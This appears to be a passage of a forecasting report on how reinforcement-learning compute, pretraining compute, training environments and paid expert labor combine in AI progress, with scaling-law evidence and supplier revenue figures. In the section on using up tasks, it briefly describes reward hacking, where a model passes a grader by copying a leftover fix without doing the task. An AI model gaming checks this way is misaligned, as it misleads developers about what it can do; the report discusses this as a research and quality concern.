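The choice of formula hardly affects the compute needed to double output, but it changes the compute needed for a sevenfold increase by a factor of more than 200. Even well below the ceiling, each additional percent of compute raises output by a smaller percentage than the last. At ρ = −1/3, one percent more compute raises output by 0.5% at the start, by 0.18% after a 100-fold increase in compute and by 0.09% after a 1,000-fold increase.

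Forethought argues that any ρ between −0.2 and 0 gives similar results in the early stages of an acceleration, when AI labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. The results are similar at 10 times, where output rises 2.8-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2-fold at ρ = 0. At 1,000 times, output rises 10-fold and 32-fold respectively, a threefold gap that could easily change a forecast.

The limit set by a scarce input sometimes has little effect until after the period of interest. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which people must always do 3% of tasks and another in which machines eventually do everything. In the long run, growth falls toward 0.5% a year in the first and explodes in the second. The two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years if machines improve at the private sector's historical rate, but they separate before 2060 if machines improve at the computer industry's rate.

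Takeoff models involve much larger increases than those in the table. If Y is measured in effective compute and the weights are equal, compute alone could produce Davidson's 10,000-fold increase only if σ were above about 0.93. At ρ = −1/3, environments would have to grow at least 1,250-fold, or become that much more useful through better methods, however many chips the lab bought.

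## Whether reinforcement-learning compute can replace pretraining compute

Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) run on the same chips, so a lab can move compute from one to the other. In the nested formula, the inner elasticity σ measures how easily pretraining compute P and RL compute Q can replace each other. Experiments suggest that σ is a little below 1 over a middle range, and much lower once RL has produced most of the improvement it can in a base model. The earlier worked example set σ to 2 for illustration.

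### What a model learns from each kind of compute

Pretraining uses compute to predict existing text, with feedback on every token, whereas RL uses it to attempt whole tasks, and the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single grade.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can gain from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token in pretraining. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits once it predicts text well. As a rough check, Ord divides GPT-4's parameter capacity, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by its roughly 10^13 training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

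A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the model solves the task half the time. At a 90% success rate, it carries 0.47 bits. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so it could learn less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token from such a grade. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which would give at most a millionth of a bit per token.

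Ord estimates the overall loss of information per hour of training at between 1,000-fold and 1,000,000-fold. He cautions that these are upper limits on learning, that graders can give partial credit, and that one bit about whether a solution works may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a forum comment.

The size of the information gap doesn't determine σ. If RL compute were always 10,000 times less informative than pretraining compute, a modeler could divide Q by 10,000 and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. Only a gap that widens during training would change the shape of the curve. This could happen if attempts get longer as training proceeds. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

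### Curves that flatten

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) finding out how performance rises with RL compute. They trained models on math problems, tested them on 1,000 held-out problems, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (Q_mid/Q)^κ)

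R₀ is the pass rate before RL and R_max is its ceiling. Q_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and κ (kappa) measures how steeply the curve rises.

In the longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. The curve's ceiling depends partly on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it.

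The performance ceiling also depends on the base model. Khatri and colleagues applied the same recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, and found a much higher ceiling. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much RL compute. If the fitted curves hold, no amount of RL would bring the smaller model up to Scout's ceiling.

This is good evidence that σ eventually falls below 1, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining compute, because the two models differ in architecture as well as size. More RL compute in these runs also meant more passes over the same problems, so some of the flattening may come from a shortage of new problems.

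Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared model sizes more cleanly in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems and measured the error rate on 500 others. On logarithmic scales, error fell in a nearly straight line as RL compute rose. The line was steeper for larger models, but it steepened less with size beyond 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion model had a lower error rate than the 72-billion one at equal compute, because each of its training steps used less compute. Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

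A better base model gains more from each unit of RL compute. That alone doesn't imply that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, because a larger model also starts from a different error rate, which affects the equal-performance curve.

The gains from RL were also narrow. Training on math problems improved performance on other math tests, barely helped with code or science questions, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Ord had guessed that RL, because of its low information content, would improve a model mainly on the kinds of tasks it trains on. In a forecast that covers many kinds of work, RL compute therefore replaces pretraining compute only on tasks close to those in the training environments.

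Tan and colleagues' straight line and Khatri and colleagues' S-curve are hard to tell apart over a limited range of compute, so the two results may not conflict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a line on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data with an average R² above 0.99, because the plateau usually appears only late in training. Extrapolations to twice the compute predicted performance well in math and less well in coding and planning. A lab that stops training early therefore can't tell whether performance would plateau, or at what level.

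### Dividing one budget between the two stages

Measuring substitution properly requires varying both pretraining and reinforcement-learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

The study pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. The last stage was RL on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

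The results fit a joint law for the share S of fairly hard puzzles that a model solves at the first attempt:

S = f(L) + g · log₁₀(Q/Q_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, f(L) is the score at a reference amount of RL compute (Q_ref = 10^20 FLOP), and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher (the rank correlation was 0.99 at Q_ref). The gain g rose with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size.

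When Shen and colleagues left single runs out of the fit, the law also predicted those runs, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. The error was about 5 points when they left out every run of the largest size. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

According to the scaling law, the best share of the compute budget for RL was about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice, and about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was. For a weak model, more pretraining was nearly always the better use of compute.

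*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why RL is inefficient on a weak base model, using a simplified mathematical model of training. If a task takes T steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it earns a reward with probability p^T. With six steps, a model that is right half the time on each step earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time earns it in 53%. A weak base model therefore uses most of its RL compute on attempts that teach it nothing. In this theory, the best share of compute to give RL can fall over some ranges as the total compute budget grows.

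Neither result fits a plain CES function well. A FLOP costs about the same in both stages, and at constant prices a CES function keeps the best split the same for any budget. A modeler could ignore the drift from 20% to 28% over a few orders of magnitude of compute, but probably not over ten.

### An equal-performance curve

The chess law is detailed enough to trace a rough equal-performance curve. At the best split, an extra FLOP improves performance by the same amount in pretraining or RL. If that split gives 28% of compute to RL, one percent more pretraining compute improves performance about 2.6 times (0.72/0.28) as much as one percent more RL compute. This ratio and the constants that Shen and colleagues report for f and for the growth of g determine the curve's slope and curvature.

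The table starts from a model with a pretraining loss of 0.49 and 10^19 FLOP of RL, which solves about 22% of the puzzles. It shows how much RL compute keeps the score unchanged as pretraining compute varies, with parameters and tokens kept in balance. Amounts are relative to this starting point. The Cobb-Douglas column has the same slope at that point and σ = 1 throughout.

| Pretraining compute | RL compute for the same score | RL compute under Cobb-Douglas | Total compute |
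|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 22 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 370 | 470 |

The curve bends slightly more than a Cobb-Douglas curve, so σ is a little below 1. It is about 0.94 at the starting point, and starting losses between 0.45 and 0.57 give values from 0.90 to 0.96. If the score rose linearly with the logarithm of each kind of compute, σ would be 1. It is lower because the returns to pretraining start to flatten on that scale and because more pretraining makes each tenfold increase in RL compute more valuable.

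Even with σ this close to 1, a lab that halved its pretraining compute would need nearly seven times as much RL compute to keep the same capability, and more than twice as much compute overall, because pretraining has the larger weight. Someone who calls RL a poor substitute may mean that σ is low or just that RL has a low weight, so it helps to ask which.

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the RL runs in the experiment, where the law probably overstates what RL can achieve. It adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in RL compute, so it has no ceiling. Shen and colleagues ran RL long enough to estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter models. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles on an easier set and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The weakest of these models could never reach 30% with any amount of RL compute, so the equal-performance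 curve for that score would become vertical.

Near such a ceiling, the S-curve's shortfall R_max − R shrinks in proportion to Q^(−κ), the same form as the parameter and data terms in the Chinchilla law. By the same derivation, σ approaches 1/(1+κ). In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, κ was about 2, which implies a σ of about one third.

That difference greatly affects a forecast in which only RL compute grows. Suppose pretraining has a weight of 0.75 in the compute index. With σ at 0.95, the index rises 1.7-fold when RL compute grows 10-fold and 4.5-fold when it grows 1,000-fold. With σ at one third, the index never rises by more than about 15%, however much RL compute grows. No single CES exponent describes both regimes, so a careful modeler would use a σ of about 0.9 while RL curves are still rising steadily and add an explicit ceiling.

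### Ord's exchange rates and the replies

For the largest models, no public experiments vary pretraining and RL compute together, and developers have released only a few charts. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses the charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots the score on AIME against RL compute, and the other against inference compute, which is the compute the finished model uses on each problem. OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes, but each covers about a 100-fold increase.

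Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, matching the gain from 3 times the inference compute takes about 10 times the RL compute, and matching the gain from 100 times takes 10,000 times. A later chart for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, is consistent with this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

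Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that increasing pretraining compute 100-fold improves performance as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. By Ord's conversion between RL and inference compute, the same improvement would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute, which is three times as many orders of magnitude as with pretraining.

These rates give the weights in a Cobb-Douglas function but don't measure the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a percentage increase in pretraining compute is worth three times the same percentage increase in RL compute, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and a lab should spend a quarter of its training compute on RL. In the chess experiments, that share was 20% to 28%. I consider this agreement weak evidence because the two settings are so different, but it makes about 0.25 a reasonable starting value for the RL weight.

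The main reply is that the RL slope reflects how labs did RL in 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord reads his slopes off a few points on unlabelled axes. It adds that RL methods have probably improved a lot, largely through better and more varied tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, performance rose more than twice as steeply with their recipe as with an older standard method. If the frontier slope has also doubled, RL's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

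The same argument has an economic version. Labs used so little RL compute at first that they could multiply it cheaply, and much faster than they could build good tasks. A curve of capability against RL compute will be too flat if it is measured while tasks lag behind compute. It should get steeper once labs spend on both in proportion, if they can get enough tasks.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that inference compute is often the more efficient way to improve a model on tasks it can already do by thinking for longer. But RL also enables models to do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking. Ord finds that much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. The gains from inference therefore depend on earlier RL, and the ten-for-three rate applies only to tasks that a model could manage either way.

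The production function should define capability Y at a fixed inference budget. Otherwise, a forecaster will credit RL compute with gains that come from using more compute each time the model runs.

### Whether RL only brings out what is already there

Researchers also disagree about what RL does to a base model. Shen and colleagues describe three positions from 2025. Yue and colleagues argue that RL mostly strengthens behaviors the base model already has, because base models match or beat RL-trained ones when each gets many attempts at a problem and one success is enough. Yuan and colleagues argue that RL combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues report both, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

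A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. In that sense it can already solve the problem, but nobody could use it to replace a worker unless something else picked out the right attempt. RL that raised the success rate from 1% to 80% would add nothing new by Yue and colleagues' standard, but it would still make the difference between automating the task and not automating it.

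On easy puzzles in the chess experiments, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves to which the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it also reinforced wrong moves. At every model size, RL raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt. It hardly changed the share solved within 16 attempts for the larger models, and extra pretraining often raised that share more than RL did.

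If RL only elicits, capability has the form

Y = H(P) · s(Q), with s(Q) between 0 and 1

where H(P) is the most that the base model could do and s(Q) is the fraction that RL has made reliable. RL compute then has a hard ceiling for each base model, and σ falls toward the low values near the top of the S-curve. If RL can discover new skills, H depends on Q as well, so the ceiling keeps rising and σ could be 1 or more.

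I think the evidence favors a capability ceiling that rises slowly with RL compute, at least with current methods. Khatri and colleagues cite a long RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that found solution strategies beyond those of its base model, so the view that RL only elicits abilities the base model already has looks too strong. But nobody has shown RL making up for a large deficit in pretraining. A modeler could run the model with a fixed ceiling and with a slowly rising one, then compare the forecast dates.

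### When RL stops being a small share

Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute between pretraining and RL. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a January 2025 model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. According to Ord, a chart in the Grok 4 launch video of July 2025 suggested that RL compute had roughly caught up with pretraining compute. In October 2025 he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not reached that point but were probably close.

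An index that adds pretraining compute and RL compute together, C = P + Q, first understates and then overstates the gain from additional RL compute as RL grows from a small share of the total to a large one. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with weights of 0.75 on pretraining and 0.25 on RL, ten times the RL compute raises capability 1.8-fold on the effective-compute scale if pretraining compute is held fixed.

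Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total compute by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. A forecaster who sees capability rise 1.8-fold on 9% more compute will record a 1.6-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, even though the lab only increased RL compute.

If RL compute starts equal to pretraining compute, the same tenfold increase in RL compute raises total compute 5.5-fold. The forecaster expects another 1.6-fold gain from efficiency and so predicts a 9-fold increase in capability, but the lab again gets only a 1.8-fold increase. The index would have worked if the lab had raised both kinds of compute in fixed proportion. Forecasts for a lab that is still shifting its budget toward RL need the two kinds of compute, P and Q, as separate inputs.

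## Whether compute can make up for too few training environments

Reinforcement-learning compute, Q, is useful only while a model has tasks worth attempting. Experiments suggest that extra compute can substitute for additional tasks of a kind the lab already has, at least for a while, but is a poor substitute for new kinds of task. The stock of environments, R, may still keep up with compute, because AI models can now build many environments themselves.

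### How labs build and grade an environment

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for Epoch AI. These startups build environments such as a working copy of Excel, where the model gets raw data and a prompt asking for a pivot table of revenue by region. A grader then compares the model's spreadsheet with a correct one. In a typical coding environment, the model gets a software project with a bug, and the grader runs tests that pass only if the model has fixed it. Sometimes another AI model grades the attempt against a list of criteria.

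A coding environment often contains only one task, but one copy of Excel can support hundreds, so a lab can have many tasks with very little variety. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules. Under that definition, another spreadsheet exercise is a new task in the same environment, because the rules have not changed.

### How a model uses up its tasks

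RL reinforces what a model's successful attempts at a task did differently from its failed ones, so the model learns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance that n attempts include at least one success and one failure is

1 − p^n − (1−p)^n

In 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 73% for a task that the model solves 2% of the time, but only 6% for one that it solves 0.1% of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A lab might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

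More compute helps with tasks that are too hard, because it allows more attempts. With 1,024 attempts instead of 64, the chance of a useful comparison on a task with a 0.1% success rate rises from 6% to 64%. Compute does little for tasks that are too easy, since a model has almost nothing to gain from a task it completes 99.9% of the time.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide compute between problems, attempts per problem and training steps. On fixed sets of a few thousand math problems, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then leveled off at 512, although they tried as many as 2,048. They argue that this plateau is expected when both the base model and the problem set are fixed.

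Even an unlimited supply of problems can stop being useful. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to sort lists of numbers, using a program that could generate lists forever. When the lists stayed short, the model eventually solved all of them and stopped learning. Most problems were too easy or too hard when the lists ranged from short to very long. Training generally worked best when the program made the lists longer each time the model's accuracy reached 90%.

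A model can also pass the grader without doing the task. In a coding environment, it might copy the fix from a later version of the project that the builders forgot to remove. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that preventing this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, was their top concern about quality. Extra compute can make reward hacking worse by giving the model more chances to find a flaw in the grader. A CES function can't represent this, because its output never falls when compute increases.

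Gains can also stop transferring to other tasks. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems that another AI model wrote. The trained model improved on easy test problems but got worse on medium ones, probably because most of the training problems were easy.

### More tasks of the same kind

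Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of RL training constant while giving models fewer distinct math problems, each repeated more often. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance, but at 100 repeats the models clearly overfitted. Labs can also repeat pretraining text, with diminishing returns.

Compute was the same in every run, so the experiment shows that the models had more distinct problems than they needed, not that compute can replace tasks. The point where performance starts to suffer is more informative about the elasticity of substitution, σ. Each further halving of the number of problems should do less damage than the last if σ is above 1, and more if σ is below 1. The experiment found no loss at 25 repeats and a clear loss at 100, which fits a σ below 1, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single setting.

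In other experiments, extra tasks helped little when compute was short. In *EvoLM* (2025), eight passes over 100,000 examples typically beat fewer passes over a larger set at the same compute. In *Learning from Less* (2026), training on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty worked as well as training on 500 easy ones. Adding more mixed problems reduced test accuracy, but the models were still improving when training stopped, so they may have needed more steps.

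Forecasters worry that a lab could have plenty of compute but too few tasks. Sancaktar and colleagues approached this case by comparing 25,000 real programming problems with 81,000. Performance flattened early with both sets. With the same compute, the smaller set plus 20,000 AI-written problems gave better results than the larger set on most coding measures. The researchers also trained models on three sets of 3,036 problems that differed only in difficulty. Medium problems gave the best balance of speed and generalization, while easy ones led to overfitting and hard ones produced too few rewards.

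### New kinds of task

Variety has a clearer effect than quantity. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training set-up, and tested them on 50 unseen environments. Models trained on more environments consistently did better. Since even one environment could generate unlimited problems, the improvement must have come from variety.

Sancaktar and colleagues compared a model trained on 20,000 problems from one programming environment with a model trained on 5,000 from each of four. The four-environment model did significantly better on math, which neither training set included. On programming tests, it solved slightly fewer problems on the first attempt but more within ten attempts.

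The most direct comparison between adding compute and adding environments uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues instead trained it on 400 new environments and gained 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. At the average rate of gain from the old problems, matching that improvement would have taken about 25,000 GPU-hours, or 22 times as much compute. The true figure is probably higher, because gains on an exhausted problem set tend to shrink. However, the new environments also adjusted their difficulty during training, so variety doesn't explain the entire difference.

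*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns to adding environments, because going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence, since the first step added 25 environments and the second added only 10.

Agents can keep improving with much more compute in a single rich environment. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games with program-generated levels. Their fitted laws predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute of the smaller runs. In both games, an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would outscore it on about four fifths of the levels. But the best model size in one game didn't rise steadily with compute, and the researchers argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments. An elasticity measured in one environment may therefore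 be wrong for another.

Estimating σ would require varying compute and environments together over a wide range, which none of these studies does. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws that include RL training data to future work.

### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) call good RL environments the bottleneck to AI progress. They point out that AlphaGo Zero used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, because it had learned only from Go games. They work at Mechanize, which builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

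The following month, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made the case with cost estimates. They assume that an attempt at a task will soon take 500,000 tokens, priced at $15 per million, as xAI's Grok 4 was at the time. Each attempt then costs $7.50 in compute, so using a task in five training runs, with 64 attempts per run, costs $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on building the task makes little sense if a bad task wastes that much compute. They predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

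A simple formula shows when the argument works. Let b be the cost of building a task, c the compute that a lab spends on it, and u the share of tasks that turn out to be usable. The cost per usable task is

(b + c)/u

Suppose, for illustration, that cheap tasks cost $100 each and half are usable, while carefully made ones cost $1,000 each and 90% are usable. The last two columns assume that the lab divides the compute equally among five runs and drops unusable tasks after the first run.

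| Compute per task | Cheap tasks | Careful tasks | Cheap tasks, with screening | Careful tasks, with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $220 | $1,122 | $212 | $1,121 |
| $1,000 | $2,200 | $2,222 | $1,400 | $2,133 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,778 | $3,080 | $3,564 |
| $10,000 | $20,200 | $12,222 | $12,200 | $11,333 |

Without screening, careful tasks are the better buy once compute exceeds about $1,000 per task. Screening raises that threshold to about $5,000, so cheap tasks are the better buy at Mechanize's own figure of $2,400. The argument for careful tasks is therefore strongest for defects that screening misses. A lab can easily spot a task that the model always fails, but it may not notice a task whose grader rewards cheating.

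The compute figure is also disputed. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a hard coding task takes $10 to $1,000 of compute. In the comments, he adds that many tasks are shorter than Mechanize assumes and that a model's public price may be three times what its compute costs the lab. In this example, cheap tasks are the better value across his whole range.

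Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, somewhat less than Mechanize predicted. Tasks that share an environment also share its cost. According to SemiAnalysis, a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, or $100 per task if it supports 200 tasks.

Erdil and colleagues call data and compute complementary, which implies that σ is below 1. They also predict that spending on the two will rise in proportion. That prediction alone wouldn't show that σ is below 1, because a lab with a Cobb-Douglas production function, where σ is 1, would also divide its budget in fixed proportions.

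### Whether the trend already includes better environments

Greenblatt wrote his post in response to people who expected a jump in AI progress once labs replaced their poor environments with good ones. He thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. On this view, labs need to keep improving their environments just to stay on the existing trend.

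He also argues that labs can afford those improvements. A $1 billion budget would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He expects AI models to contribute gradually, because they can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build excellent ones alone.

Greenblatt's argument is mainly about how fast R grows. Whatever σ is, the trend can continue as long as environments and RL compute grow together, so his view is compatible with a low σ. He and Mechanize disagree mostly about how much labs will spend on a typical environment. A forecaster who accepts his argument still has to explain where the next tenfold increase in useful environments will come from.

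### Environments that AI models build

Automatic generation is one possible source of training environments. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) produced 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each, while building them by hand takes hours per task.

A low price per environment can mislead if most of the environments are unusable. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn past software fixes into coding environments. The agents installed each project and wrote tests, and the system checked that the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. Building 45,320 environments cost $891,000, or about $20 each. Having models attempt the tasks and removing those that were too easy or impossible cost another $576,000. About 9,000 environments remained, at roughly $163 each, still below the lowest price interviewees gave.

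Fu and colleagues found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training data, with no sign of a plateau. But they trained their models to imitate successful attempts, so the result may not hold for RL.

Other projects have had similar quality problems. According to *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in raw AI-generated web environments could be completed, and models learned better after the researchers verified the environments. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) accepts a generated environment only if its reference solution earns full reward. This check catches impossible tasks but not graders that accept wrong answers.

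Task difficulty may be a more lasting limit. *AutoGym* (2026) observes that models can generally solve tasks that a model of the same class wrote in a single pass. Sancaktar and colleagues partly got around this by showing the task-writing model how well a solver had done and letting it revise the problem over six rounds. This produced about four times as many usable problems as the same number of independent attempts.

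Some tasks are much easier to create and check than to solve. A program can make a Sudoku puzzle by hiding numbers in a finished grid, and it can check an answer to the puzzle without being able to solve it. When Zeng and colleagues asked leading AI models to design environments for such tasks in 2025, the models often struggled, so the researchers built all 400 environments by hand.

The public stock of coding environments has nevertheless grown very fast. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists 2,438 tasks in one of the first open collections, from 2025, and more than 8,000 and 50,000 in later ones. *SWE-MILE* (2026) cites a 2026 project that reached about a million, roughly 400 times the first figure. If only a fifth of the million are usable, as in Fu and colleagues' collection, the increase is closer to 80-fold. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) still calls the availability of executable environments a bottleneck.

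### Consequences for σ and the growth of the stock

Generating environments automatically raises R, but it doesn't by itself change σ. If a modeler counts only human-built environments, compute spent on generation will look as though it replaces environments directly, and the estimated σ will be too high. That estimate would fail for tasks that AI models can't build. Counting usable generated environments in R avoids this error.

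The table shows how much the combined index of RL compute and environments, weighted equally, rises when RL compute grows 100-fold.

| Growth in usable environments | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.3 | 30 |
| 3-fold | 5.8 | 12 | 34 |
| 10-fold | 18 | 27 | 43 |
| 100-fold | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mechanize's argument fits the first two columns, where most of the extra compute is wasted if the supply of environments grows slowly. Greenblatt's argument implies that the supply will grow fast enough to sustain the trend, which makes σ less important. Someone optimistic about generating environments automatically can expect the results in the bottom rows even if σ is low.

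A σ of 0.5 to 0.8 is reasonable to try for a shortage of variety, though the experiments don't determine the value. If the shortage is only of tasks of the same kind, a modeler could ignore it until each task has been used about 25 times, at least in math. The growth rate of R should also differ by field. Software projects come with tests and records of past fixes, so the number of usable coding environments might grow almost as fast as compute. In fields such as law, where a program can't easily check the work, growth may depend on how quickly experts can write tasks and reliable grading criteria.

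## Paid expert labor as an input

Expert labor for writing tasks and grading criteria is harder to scale than compute. Chips get cheaper every year, but an hour of a lawyer's time doesn't, and some specialties have few people to hire. A forecast that treats expert labor like compute will therefore underestimate what it costs to keep training data growing.

### What experts make

Labs pay experts for several kinds of work. An investment banker could build a financial model of a company step by step, as a demonstration for an AI model to imitate. She could compare two AI-written financial models and choose the better one, which is a preference judgment. She could write a rubric, a list of criteria that another AI model uses to grade attempts. Or she could help build an environment by designing its tasks.

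An hour of an expert's time can provide more training signal when spent on a rubric or an environment, which can be used to grade thousands of attempts, than on a demonstration, which gives the model one example. The value of a rubric therefore depends on how much reinforcement-learning compute the lab has to generate those attempts.

Besiroglu and colleagues describe the simpler work behind early chatbots, for which contractors labeled text and images in bulk, often for a few dollars an hour. They argue that models have now mastered the basics, and that teaching a model a job such as running a company's servers takes specialists who work on the tasks full-time for months. They have a commercial interest in this claim because they sell the training environments such specialists build, but other suppliers have also turned to experts. Forethought notes that Scale AI, a large data supplier,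 has shifted from crowd workers to credentialed experts who write demonstrations and build environments.

In Project Mercury, for example, OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations, according to press reports that Forethought cites. Such demonstrations add coverage to the training data that finished spreadsheets can't.

Labs also buy records of ordinary work. A record of what a user did in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). These prices come from unnamed people in the industry cited in 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on China's data suppliers.

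### The size of the market

The best figures are for Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals for AI labs. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, supplied 91% of the revenue. In November, Mercor's chief executive claimed sales of $250 million in the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

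Figures for the other suppliers are less reliable. Gondola, reposting Forbes, gives Surge AI's 2024 revenue as $1.2 billion. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives an unconfirmed $1.4 billion for 2025. Scale AI had sales of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Zhu and Kang in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Scale AI (2026) gave no revenue figure when it announced a new chief executive in July, and it now sells applications as well as data.

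Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, gives figures for two more suppliers, Handshake and micro1. The micro1 figure comes from an unnamed source. CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports Snorkel AI's own figure, which was only about $20 million a year earlier.

| Supplier | Revenue per year | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | November 2026 | Chief executive's claim, latest month times 12 |
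| Scale AI | $2 billion | 2025 | Company's expectation |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Handshake | Over $1 billion | Early 2026 | Press report, annualized |
| micro1 | $500 million | August 2026 | Unnamed source, annualized |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million | September 2026 | Company's claim, annualized |

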